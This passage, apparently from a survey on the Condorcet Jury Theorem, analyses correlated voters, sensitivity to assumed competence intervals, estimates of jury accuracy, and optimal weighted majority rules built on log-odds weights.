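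Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If voters copy a leader one time in ten, the average covariance stays above zero however large the electorate grows, yet accuracy still tends to 1. The condition rules out a cause that affects every voter, such as a single news source or a shared set of misleading figures. Whether a large electorate satisfies the condition is an empirical question.

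### Voters who influence one another

Braha and de Aguiar model how correlation arises when people talk before voting. Their voters start with no information. A few leaders never change their minds, some backing the right option and some the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen voter meets another voter or a leader and copies that person's opinion with probability *r*, or otherwise adopts the opposite one. After many steps, everyone except the leaders votes.

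If anyone can meet anyone and *r* is above one half, the result is again equivalent to a shared draw, this time from a beta distribution. Suppose three leaders are right, two are wrong, and voters always copy. Each voter is then right with probability 0.6, and the majority's accuracy tends to 0.69 as the number of voters grows. If the voters had listened only to the leaders, their votes would be independent and the majority's accuracy would tend to 1. Braha and de Aguiar prove that when copying is more common than opposing and the right option has more support among the leaders, the majority is more accurate than one of its members but less accurate than it would have been without the conversations.

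Opposition makes the outcome worse in large groups. With the same five leaders and 501 voters, if voters take the opposite view one time in ten, each voter is right with probability 0.504 and the majority with probability about 0.53. Both figures tend to one half as the electorate grows. Braha and de Aguiar describe this as a tipping point, since any fixed amount of opposition, however small, causes it. But the result depends on keeping the number of leaders fixed while the number of voters grows, so that the leaders, who are the only sources of information, become a vanishing share of the people each voter hears from. If the number of leaders grows in proportion to the electorate, their formulas imply that competence stays above one half, the correlation shrinks like 1/*n*, and accuracy tends to 1.

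They also ran simulations in which 501 voters could meet only their own contacts (about eight each on average) and the leaders. They compared four kinds of network, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

| Network | Correlation between votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | close to the model in which anyone can meet anyone | close to that model |
| A few highly connected hubs | higher than with random links | lower |
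| Ring of neighbours | lower than with random links | higher |
| Ring with a few long-distance links | lower than with random links | higher |

Hubs act as unofficial opinion leaders because many voters copy them. In a ring, an error tends to stay in one neighbourhood, as in Pivato's local case. When Braha and de Aguiar increased the share of the ring's local links replaced with long-distance ones from 1% to 20%, the ring's advantage over random links shrank. In all four networks, the majority was still more accurate than a single voter and less accurate than a group that hadn't talked.

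That last result is weak evidence about discussion in general. These voters have no evidence of their own to exchange, so talking can only spread opinions and make votes more alike. When committee members know different things, discussion may improve their competence enough to outweigh the harm from more correlated votes.

### Checking real votes for dependence

Anyone with a set of past questions whose answers are known can test for dependence. For each question, calculate the share of the *n* voters who were right, then find the mean $\bar s$ of these shares and their variance across questions. If votes are independent and each voter's competence is the same on every question, the variance should be no more than $\bar s(1-\bar s)/n$, apart from sampling error. With an average correlation ρ between votes, the ratio of the observed variance to this figure is

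$$\frac{\text{observed variance}}{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}\approx 1+(n-1)\rho$$

If 25 voters with a mean competence of 0.75 vote independently, the share of correct votes has a variance of 0.0075. If they all have the same competence on each question, drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, the variance is 0.0275, nearly four times as much. The standard deviation rises from 9 to 17 percentage points.

The test is more sensitive for larger groups. With 100 questions, chance alone rarely pushes the ratio above about 1.3. The test can therefore detect a correlation of roughly 0.01 among 25 voters, but among five voters the correlation must be about 0.07 to be detected. A small panel needs a long record before its members can be treated as independent.

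Differences in competence between the members of a fixed panel reduce the variance, so they can't cause a false alarm, but they can hide a weak correlation. If 25 members' competences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the expected ratio under independence is about 0.89 instead of 1. When individual records are available, it is better to compare the observed variance with the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the members, divided by *n*.

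A high ratio doesn't show whether the questions vary in difficulty, the voters share evidence or they copy one another. It also doesn't determine the ceiling on accuracy, because distributions with the same mean and correlation can have different ceilings. A histogram of the share of voters who were right on each question is more informative. In a large group, the proportion of questions that most voters got wrong directly estimates the error rate that adding voters won't remove. In a small group, some of those wrong majorities are due to chance, so the modeller has to fit a distribution of question competences to the vote counts to estimate that rate.

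## Testing how much the choice of interval matters

A modeller who can't measure competence has to choose an interval, and someone else could reasonably choose a different one. A sensitivity test shows how much the results depend on that choice. The test below again draws each voter's competence separately, so average accuracy depends only on the interval's midpoint. It starts from the interval 0.5 to 0.7 because the standard interval, 0.5 to 1, makes large groups so accurate that most changes to it would barely affect the results.

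The first changes move one end of the interval at a time, the next shift the whole interval up or down, and the last widen or narrow it around the same midpoint.

| Change | Interval | Midpoint | 5 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |
| Lower end down | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.593 | 0.694 | 0.844 | 0.999 |
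| Lower end up | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.940 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Upper end down | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.593 | 0.694 | 0.844 | 0.999 |
| Upper end up | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.940 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Upper end up to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.896 | 0.997 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Whole interval down | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Whole interval up | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.837 | 0.983 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
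| Narrower | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |
| Wider | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |

Moving either end by 0.1 shifts the midpoint by 0.05, so a mistake about the upper end matters as much as an equal mistake about the lower end. Raising the upper end from 0.7 to 1 increases the accuracy of five voters from 0.683 to 0.896.

The width of the interval affects only how much majority accuracy varies between groups. For five voters and an interval with a midpoint of 0.6, the standard deviation is about two percentage points when the width is 0.1 and nine points when it is 0.4.

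Overestimating the midpoint is usually a more serious mistake than underestimating it. If a modeller assumes a midpoint of 0.60 for a group of 101 voters, accuracy is 13.5 percentage points lower than predicted when the true midpoint is 0.55, but only two points higher when it is 0.65.

When accuracy is close to 1, it helps to compare error rates as well. Lowering the bottom of the standard interval from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the accuracy of 25 voters only slightly, from 0.997 to 0.983, but the majority is wrong five times as often.

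### Why results are fragile near one half

The slope of the curve of accuracy against competence shows how much a small error in the midpoint matters. It equals *n* times the probability that the other *n* − 1 votes tie:

$$\frac{dP_n}{dp}=n\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(n-1)/2}$$

The curve is steepest at one half. Arrhenius and Markström note that the slope there grows like √(2*n*/π), where *n* is the number of voters. Raising the midpoint from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 1.9 percentage points to the majority's accuracy with five voters, 4.0 with 25, 8.0 with 101 and 23.7 with 1,001. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.76 adds about one point with five voters and about a tenth of a point with 25.

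The number of voters needed is just as sensitive, since halving the midpoint's distance from one half roughly quadruples it. With competences between 0.50 and 0.54, a group needs about 1,700 voters to be right 95% of the time. If the lower end is 0.48 instead, the group needs about 6,800, and if the lower end is 0.46, no number of voters is enough.

Grofman and colleagues give a formula for the cost of such a mistake. Suppose a planner chooses *N* voters on the assumption that their competence is *p*, but it turns out to be lower by *x* and is still above one half. To reach the planned accuracy, the group needs about *y* extra voters, where

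$$y=N\,\frac{x\,(2p-1-x)}{4p(1-p)\,(p-x-\frac12)^2}$$

A group of 25 voters with an assumed competence of 0.60 needs 78 more voters to be as accurate as expected if their true competence is 0.55, and 625 more if it is 0.52.

Published figures for competences this close to one half are worth recalculating. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) repeats an older claim that 10,000 voters with competence 0.51 are right 99.97% of the time. The binomial formula gives 97.7%, so the majority is wrong on 2.3% of questions instead of 0.03%.

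### Intervals that include voters worse than chance

An interval can extend below one half without making large groups unreliable. A third of the voters drawn from 0.4 to 0.7 are worse than chance, yet average accuracy is the same as for 0.5 to 0.6, where no voter is. But accuracy varies more from panel to panel with the wider interval. For five voters, the standard deviation of majority accuracy is about seven points for the wider interval and two for the narrower one. About one in ten five-voter panels drawn from 0.4 to 0.7 has a mean competence below one half, but this almost never happens in groups of 101.

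Lowering the interval by another 0.1, to 0.3–0.6, reverses the effect of group size. Average accuracy now falls from 0.407 with five voters to 0.306 with 25, 0.156 with 101 and 0.001 with 1,001. A third of the voters are still better than chance, but the midpoint of the interval is 0.45, so the majority is usually wrong.

When competences range from 0.4 to 0.6, average accuracy is exactly one half for groups of every odd size. Individual groups vary around that average, and the variation hardly shrinks as groups grow. The standard deviation of accuracy is 4.8 percentage points for five voters and 4.6 for a very large group. About two thirds of large groups have an accuracy between 0.45 and 0.55. A larger group's mean competence tends to be closer to one half, by a factor of √*n*, but accuracy becomes more sensitive to mean competence by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

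A wider interval around one half makes accuracy vary more from group to group. If competences range from 0 to 1, about two thirds of large groups have an accuracy between 0.24 and 0.76. A drawn group's accuracy can fall outside the limits of 0.39 and 0.61 that Owen and colleagues found for a mean competence of exactly one half, because the group's own mean is only close to one half.

With such an interval, voting in any particular large group is nearly always somewhat better or somewhat worse than a coin toss, and nobody can tell which without knowing more about the members. A modeller who reports only the average would miss this and conclude that voting is no better than a coin toss.

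### The probability that the theorem holds

The outcome therefore depends on whether mean competence is above one half. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* examines how likely it is that majority accuracy tends to 1 when there is no evidence about the voters. It uses two levels of probability. On the lower level, the voters' competences are fixed and their votes are random. On the upper level, the competences are random.

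With two voters, every possible pair of competences is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of a set of pairs is its area. For example, the pairs that add up to less than 1 fill half the square. With infinitely many voters, each sequence of competences is a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. The measure that extends length and area to this cube is equivalent to drawing each competence independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

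Under this measure, the set of sequences for which accuracy tends to 1 has probability zero. The same is true for any other distribution with a mean of one half, and the result still holds if the voters' distributions differ slightly. Accuracy almost surely tends to 1 if the mean is above one half and to 0 if it is below.

The proof considers how far the expected number of right votes lies above half the total, measured in standard deviations:

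$$Q_n=\frac{\sum p_i-\frac n2}{\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Under Berend and Paroush's condition, accuracy tends to 1 only if *Q*ₙ grows without limit, unless most voters are infallible. When the mean of the draws is one half, *Q*ₙ is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, with a mean of zero and a spread that stays the same as voters join, so it is unlikely to exceed a high value however large the group. When the mean is above one half by a fixed amount, *Q*ₙ grows in proportion to √*n*.

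Having some excellent voters doesn't change this. When competence is uniform from 0 to 1, a tenth of the voters are right more than 90% of the time, but another tenth are wrong just as often.

The paper concludes that people who invoke the theorem need strong evidence of voters' competence. That is sensible advice, but a probability of zero makes the case for it look stronger than it is. If the density of competence rises slightly across the range, from 0.94 to 1.06, instead of being 1 throughout, the mean becomes 0.51 and the probability that accuracy tends to 1 jumps from zero to one. Yet a majority of 1,001 such voters is right with probability only 0.737. With a mean of 0.5001, accuracy also tends to 1 with probability one, but reaching 95% would take about 68 million voters. Whether accuracy eventually tends to 1 is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any group that could actually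 meet.

The probability of zero also depends on knowing that mean competence is exactly one half, which someone with no evidence about voters wouldn't know. The paper notes that if all voters share a single competence, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the theorem holds with probability one half. The same is true of unequal voters if their unknown mean is as likely to be above one half as below it. Ignorance about voters is therefore a reason to be uncertain about the theorem, not to be sure that it fails.

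### Reasons to expect competence above chance

Goodin and Estlund mention a simple argument that mean competence is above one half, based on the difficulty of seeing how uninformed people could do systematically worse than chance. People who know nothing can only guess, and guesses are right half the time. They would do worse only if something pushed many people towards the same wrong answer, such as a misleading source they all use. If good evidence is more common than misleading evidence, mean competence over a broad class of questions is above one half, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes as plausible.

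*Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) makes a more formal argument, using a model of how people use evidence. Two options are equally likely to be correct, and each voter privately receives a clue. If the clue points to the correct option with the same probability whichever option that is, a rational voter who knows this probability always does better than chance. Even a clue that is usually wrong is useful, because the voter can choose the other option.

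Cato then shows that this guarantee fails when one kind of clue is rare. Suppose voters receive clue A with probability 0.3 if option L is correct and 0.1 if option R is correct, and otherwise receive clue B. Clue A is three times as likely under L, so voters who receive it choose L. Clue B is more likely under R, so the others choose R. Each voter is right with probability 0.9 when R is correct but only 0.3 when L is correct.

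These voters have an overall competence of 0.6, but a large majority always chooses R and is right only half the time. Nobody has reasoned badly or received false information. Cato compares this to people with a fever who wonder whether they have COVID-19. If 10% of infected people lose their sense of taste or smell and only 1% of the others do, most infected people will lack the symptom and reasonably conclude they probably have something else.

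The problem in Cato's example comes partly from the voting rule. R receives about 90% of the votes when it is correct and 70% when it isn't, so a large group that required 80% to choose R would almost always be right. Under simple majority, a model that assumes independent votes and a competence of 0.6 would be badly wrong about the group's accuracy. Even a sound argument that mean competence is above one half doesn't establish how competence varies from question to question.

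The argument that people who are usually wrong could reverse their answers is weaker. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* notes that people in experiments typically overestimate how often they are right. It adds that even people who knew they were usually wrong might not be willing to vote against their own opinion. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* as possible grounds for assuming a mean below one half.

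The arguments for competence above chance are reasonable for broad classes of questions, but none of them provides a number.

### What a vote count reveals

Vote counts can narrow voters' competence to two values. Goodin and Estlund point out that when many equally competent people vote independently, the share of correct votes is close to their competence. If 60% choose one option and 40% the other, competence must be near 0.6 or near 0.4. For 1,000 voters, the standard deviation of the share is about 1.5 percentage points, so both values are quite precise. But the split can't show which is correct, because it is equally likely whether competence is 0.6 and the majority is right or competence is 0.4 and the majority is wrong. When each voter's competence is drawn separately, the same holds for the mean, and the split gives no information about the width of the interval.

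Goodin and Estlund suggest asking which of the two values is more believable for the subject being voted on. After a 70 to 30 split, someone inclined to trust other people will find 0.7 much easier to believe than 0.3. After a split of 50.1 to 49.9, they will find 0.501 and 0.499 about equally believable. There is therefore more reason to trust the result of a landslide than that of a narrow victory, even in an electorate of millions.

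Bayes' rule makes this precise. If both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, then after a 60 to 40 split in a very large electorate, the odds that the majority is right are

$$\frac{f(0.6)}{f(0.4)}$$

where *f* is the density that the observer gave to each possible value of mean competence before the vote. The result depends heavily on that choice:

| Density of mean competence before the vote | 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 | 70 to 30 |
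|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 0 to 1, in proportion to competence | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the observer has ruled out a competence below one half, so every majority is right. In the second row, even a landslide gives no evidence about which option is correct. Goodin and Estlund's view fits the third row, where the probability that the majority is right equals its share of the vote.

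Sometimes neither value is believable. Only two US senators voted against the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in 1964, which would imply a competence of about 0.98 or 0.02. Goodin and Estlund think it more likely that the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson, so their votes weren't independent. They would be equally suspicious of a 90 to 10 vote on a racially charged issue in an electorate that was 90% white and 10% black.

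A long series of votes doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Grofman and colleagues describe a method, going back to Poisson, for estimating both jurors' competence *p* and the share *g* of defendants who are guilty from the outcomes of many trials. In this model a juror votes to convict with probability

$$pg+(1-p)(1-g)$$

Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *g* with 1 − *g* leaves this probability unchanged, along with the probability of every vote count. Jurors with competence 0.9 in a court where 70% of defendants are guilty would produce the same distribution of vote counts as jurors with competence 0.1 in a court where 30% are guilty, so the method works only if the analyst assumes that jurors are better than chance.

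### Estimates from jury trials

The truth about a criminal case is rarely known for certain, but a second opinion can help to estimate how often juries are right. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used 290 US criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in which the judge reported the verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials. If each is right with probability *p* and they err independently, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives *p* = 0.87 or 0.13, so this method has the same ambiguity as a vote count. Spencer chose the higher value. The same calculation gives 0.89 for an earlier study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s, where judge and jury agreed 80% of the time.

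Spencer thinks these figures are probably too high. Judges and juries hear the same evidence, so they are likely to make some of the same errors, and agreeing on a wrong verdict raises their estimated accuracy. If shared evidence accounts for five of the 77 percentage points of agreement, the estimate falls from 0.87 to 0.83. Judges may also be somewhat more accurate than juries, which would lower the estimate for juries further.

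With a more detailed model, Spencer estimated that juries convicted 25% of defendants who weren't guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were, with standard errors of seven and three percentage points. Jury accuracy was therefore about 0.75 for defendants who weren't guilty and 0.86 for those who were. Both are well above one half, so there is no sign of the lopsided competence in Cato's example. But one half is a low standard here. The error rates and the juries' 70% conviction rate imply that nearly three quarters of the defendants were guilty, so convicting everyone would have been right that often.

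These estimates apply to whole juries after deliberation, but a model of voting needs the competence of individual jurors. If twelve jurors made independent errors and decided by majority, with a coin toss for ties, each would need a competence of about 0.66 for the jury to be right 87% of the time. If they all made the same errors, each would need 0.87. Intervals centered on either value, such as 0.52 to 0.80 or 0.74 to 1, would fit the same estimate. The trials also came from only four places, two of them chosen because their juries often failed to reach a verdict, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

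If a modeller has voters' answers to past questions whose correct answers are known, the share that voters got right estimates the midpoint directly. If errors are independent, the standard error is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of voters' answers. Forty questions put to 25 voters give 1,000 answers and a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a midpoint of 0.55 from 0.5. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.5 takes about 10,000 answers, and more if voters tend to make the same mistakes.

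## Weighting votes by known competence

A long enough record of past answers shows how good a group's members are on average and which of them are better than others. The group can then give more weight to its better members' votes. We assume for now that the group knows every member's competence exactly and that votes are independent. Errors in the weights matter only when competence has to be estimated.

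### The log-odds weight

Let options A and B be equally likely to be correct before the vote. A voter with competence *p* chooses A with probability *p* if A is correct and 1 − *p* if B is. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Because the votes are independent, these factors multiply:

$$\frac{\Pr(A\mid\text{votes})}{\Pr(B\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\text{ chose }A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\Big/\prod_{i\text{ chose }B}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

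The group should choose A when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A is the more probable option when

$$\sum_{i\text{ chose }A}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;>\sum_{i\text{ chose }B}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each voter thus has a *log-odds weight*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A *weighted majority rule* adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. With log-odds weights, the group picks the more probable option for every pattern of votes, so no other rule for combining the votes can be right more often.

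Nitzan and Paroush published this theorem in 1982. Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and it is the central result of his 1984 paper with Bernard Grofman. Shapley and Grofman then learned that engineers already had the same mathematics, for instance in a 1961 thesis on building reliable digital systems from redundant parts. Berend and Kontorovich point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that machine-learning researchers know the rule as naive Bayes.

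| Competence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A voter with competence 0.5 has zero weight, because their vote is no more informative than a coin toss. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts towards B. A voter with competence 0.4 picks the wrong option 60% of the time and is as useful as one with competence 0.6, as long as the group knows to reverse the vote. The weight grows without limit as competence approaches 1, and an infallible voter decides the outcome alone. One voter with competence 0.9 outweighs five voters with competence 0.6 who all vote the other way, but not six.

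The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, since changing it multiplies all the weights by the same number. The weights that Shapley and Grofman label as natural logarithms are actually base-10 logarithms.

Uneven prior odds add a term to the sum. The 90 per cent prior probability of option A in the earlier example has the same effect as an extra member with competence 0.9 who always votes for A. This member's weight of 2.20 is greater than the combined weight of 1.22 for the three voters with competence 0.6 who choose B.

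If a voter is more accurate when one option is correct than when the other is, the voter's two possible votes need different weights. Suppose a radiologist spots 80% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. A report of a tumour is eight times as likely when there is one as when there isn't, so its weight is ln 8, or 2.08. An all-clear is 4.5 times as likely when there is no tumour as when there is one, so its weight is ln 4.5, or 1.50.

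### Two strong members and three weak ones

Shapley and Grofman consider a group with competences (0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Each strong member's vote has a weight of 2.20, and each weak member's has 0.41. The three weak members have a combined weight of 1.22, less than that of one strong member, so they can't overrule the two strong members when they agree. When the strong members disagree, their weights cancel and the other three decide by majority.

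The two strong members are both right with probability 0.81 and split with probability 0.18. When they split, the three voters at 0.6 decide the outcome, and their majority is correct with probability 0.648. The group's accuracy with weighted votes is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 0.927, compared with 0.900 for its best member alone and 0.877 for a simple majority.

The weighted rule and the simple majority give different results only when the two strong members agree and all three weak members vote against them. The probability that this happens and the strong pair is right is 0.81 × 0.064 = 0.052, and the probability that it happens and the pair is wrong is 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.002. Weighting therefore raises accuracy by the difference, which is five percentage points.

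Many other weights produce the same decisions, because the outcome depends only on which sets of members can outvote the rest. In this group, weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 work just as well. So do 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15, even though the two strong members are equally competent and get very different weights.

In a group with competences (0.55, 0.60, 0.70), the third member's weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two members' combined weight of 0.61. The best rule is therefore the *expert rule*, under which the group follows its most competent member and ignores the rest. Raising the first member's competence to 0.65 makes simple majority the best rule. The switch happens when that competence reaches 0.609, and accuracy doesn't jump there because both rules are right with probability 0.70.

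Shapley and Grofman find it counterintuitive that a person's log-odds weight depends only on that person's competence, not on the size of the group or the quality of its other members. The other members do affect how often that weight changes the outcome. When two voters of competence 0.6 join three of competence 0.9, each newcomer has a positive weight, but no combination of votes lets them change the outcome. Accuracy therefore stays at 0.972 instead of falling as it does under simple majority. With log-odds weights, a new member can never make the group less accurate, since the group could always have ignored the newcomer.

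### What the width of the interval adds

With separate draws, the width of the competence interval does not affect the average accuracy of a simple majority, but it does affect that of a weighted vote. In the earlier example of fair and double-headed coins, an observer who could see which kind of coin produced each toss would ignore the fair ones. In the corresponding group of three voters, each with competence 0.5 or 1, the weighted rule fails only if all three are guessing and the resulting guess is wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.938, compared with 0.844 for simple majority.

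For competences drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, average accuracy under three rules is as follows.

| Voters | Simple majority | Expert rule | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| 9 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| 25 | 0.9966 | 0.981 | 0.9997 |

Weighting reduces the number of voters needed for an average accuracy of 95% from nine to six, and for 99% from 19 to twelve.

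Weighting improves accuracy very little when competence ranges from 0.7 to 0.8, an interval with the same midpoint. The weights then range from 0.85 to 1.39, so no member of a group of three can outweigh the other two, and the weighted rule is identical to simple majority. In a group of five, the two best members can narrowly outweigh the other three, but the gain is less than 0.4 of a percentage point even for the profile most favourable to weighting, (0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7).

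Weighting helps most when a simple majority does no better than chance. With competences drawn from 0.4 to 0.6, a simple majority of 101 voters has an average accuracy of one half. If the group knows each voter's competence and weights the votes accordingly, it can reach about 0.88.

### Error rates with log-odds weights

For every pattern of right and wrong votes there is a mirror image, in which everyone who was right is wrong and the reverse. The weighted rule decides correctly in whichever of the two is more probable and wrongly in the other. Its probability of error is therefore the sum, over all such pairs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. (Berend and Kontorovich use this argument to prove that the rule is optimal, but the sums in their lemma count each pair twice and need halving.)

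The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. For a pattern and its mirror image, that product contains *p*(1 − *p*) once for each voter, so it is the same for every pair. There are 2^(*n*−1) pairs, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})\ \le\ \frac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}2\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Adding a voter who is right with probability 0.6 multiplies this limit on the error by 0.98, while adding one who is right with probability 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the limit shrinks at the same exponential rate as the error, and that no other way of combining the votes does better.

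When each voter's competence is drawn separately, averaging over groups replaces each factor with its average over the interval. The curve √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is a semicircle of radius one half, and the part from 0.5 to 1 is a quarter circle with area π/16. Doubling the height and dividing by the width of the interval gives an average factor of π/4. The average error therefore falls at a rate of ln(4/π), or about 0.242, per voter.

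In a typical group, the logarithms of the factors are averaged instead. On the interval from 0.5 to 1, ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*) has an average of −2, so the rate is

$$-\Big[\ln 2+\tfrac12\times(-2)\Big]=1-\ln 2\approx0.307$$

The table sets these rates beside those for simple majority on three intervals with midpoint 0.75.

| Interval | Average error, simple | Average error, weighted | Typical group, simple | Typical group, weighted |
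|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.145 | 0.148 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.144 | 0.242 | 0.167 | 0.307 |

When all competences are close to one half, the log-odds weight is roughly 4(*p* − ½), and the benefit of weighting has a simple form. It is worth as much as multiplying the number of voters by

$$1+\frac{v}{(m-\frac12)^2}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the interval and *v* is the variance of a draw. For a narrow interval that starts at one half, the multiplier is 4/3, however narrow the interval is. With 101 voters drawn from 0.5 to 0.7, weighting raises average accuracy from 0.979 to about 0.991, so the group makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

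Weighting also changes what happens when each recruit is weaker than the last. Berend and Kontorovich show that accuracy tends to 1 exactly when the sum of

$$\Big(p_i-\tfrac12\Big)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

over the voters grows without limit. Near one half each term is about 4(*p* − ½)², so the condition is that the squared distances from one half add up to infinity. In the earlier sequence where the *i*th voter's competence is 0.5 + 0.4/√*i* and a simple majority levels off, log-odds weights take accuracy towards certainty, although slowly. If competence falls faster, as 0.5 + 0.4/*i*, even the weighted rule doesn't reach certainty, but its accuracy never drops below the first voter's 0.9.

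### How often each rule is the best one

A group that can rank its members but doesn't know their exact competences can't calculate log-odds weights, but it can use a fixed rule that gives more weight to higher-ranked members. If every member is better than chance, a small group has only a few such rules to choose from, because many sets of weights produce identical decisions. Berend and Sapir's *Between the expert and majority rules* lists two different weighted majority rules for three members, seven for five and 135 for seven, but 172,958 for nine.

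Nitzan and Paroush drew competences uniformly from 0.5 to 1 and recorded the optimal rule for each group, which is the rule that log-odds weights produce. With three members, the expert rule was optimal in 67.5% of groups and simple majority in the other 32.5%. The table shows their results for five-member groups, with members listed from most to least competent. It also gives each rule's average accuracy over all groups drawn from the same interval.

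| Weights | How the group decides | Optimal in | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | follows the best member unless the next three all disagree | 22.9% | 0.932 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | follows the best member (expert rule) | 19.9% | 0.917 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | follows the best member if the second, the third, or both the fourth and fifth agree | 19.4% | 0.930 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | follows the majority of the best three | 17.5% | 0.922 |
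| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | follows the best member unless all the others disagree | 10.7% | 0.928 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | follows the best two if they agree, otherwise the majority of the rest | 7.4% | 0.920 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | follows the simple majority | 2.2% | 0.896 |

Berend and Harmse (1993), in *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information*, extended the comparison to larger panels and found that the expert rule's lead over simple majority becomes enormous. That lead is in the chance of being the optimal rule, which is different from accuracy, and Berend and Sapir explicitly warn against confusing the two. The third column therefore doesn't show that groups should follow their best member rather than the majority.

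The expert rule is optimal only if the group should follow its best member even when everyone else disagrees. In groups of five with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, such a split occurs on 2.5% of questions. Simple majority is optimal only if the three weakest members should prevail over the two strongest. A rule can be suboptimal in nearly every group and still be right on nearly every question, because the splits it handles badly are rare. Conversely, the expert rule is optimal more often than all but one of the other rules, yet it ranks sixth out of seven in average accuracy.

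In larger groups, the rule that is more often optimal can be less accurate on average. Berend and Harmse's formulas imply that with nine members the expert rule is optimal in about 0.9% of groups, at least 45 times as often as simple majority. Yet the two rules have almost the same average accuracy, 0.950 for the expert rule and 0.951 for simple majority. With 25 members, the expert rule is still far more likely to be optimal, but it is wrong more than five times as often as simple majority. This is because the best member's average error falls only in proportion to 1/(*n* + 1) as the group grows, while the majority's falls exponentially.

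Even the chance of being optimal depends heavily on the distribution of competence. Berend and Sapir repeated the calculation for the family of distributions described earlier, in which α = 1 is the uniform case and mean competence rises with α. For five members they found:

| α | Mean competence | Expert rule optimal | Simple majority optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.600 | 74% | under 1% |
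| 0.5 | 0.667 | 48% | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.750 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.833 | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.955 | under 1% | 40% |

When α is small, an occasional very good member outweighs all the others. When α is large, everybody is very good and the weights are more alike, so simple majority is more likely than the expert rule to be optimal. For any fixed α, both percentages tend to zero as the group grows. The percentage for simple majority falls much faster, so the paper's general conclusion favours the expert rule despite the last three rows.

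### Choosing among simple rules

In the table for five-member groups, the best fixed rule reaches an average accuracy of 0.932 and requires little more than a ranking of members by competence. Exact log-odds weights reach 0.939. Most of the gain over simple majority therefore comes from knowing the ranking. A group that knows its members' competences but wants a rule it can explain in a sentence loses little accuracy if it chooses a suitable fixed rule.

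*Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) examines how to search for the most accurate rule within a family of rules. One family gives the most competent member extra weight and everyone else one vote each. As the extra weight increases, accuracy rises to a single peak and then declines, so the search can stop once accuracy starts to fall. Another family follows the most competent member unless the next few most competent members all disagree. Accuracy also has a single peak as the number of people needed to overrule that member increases.

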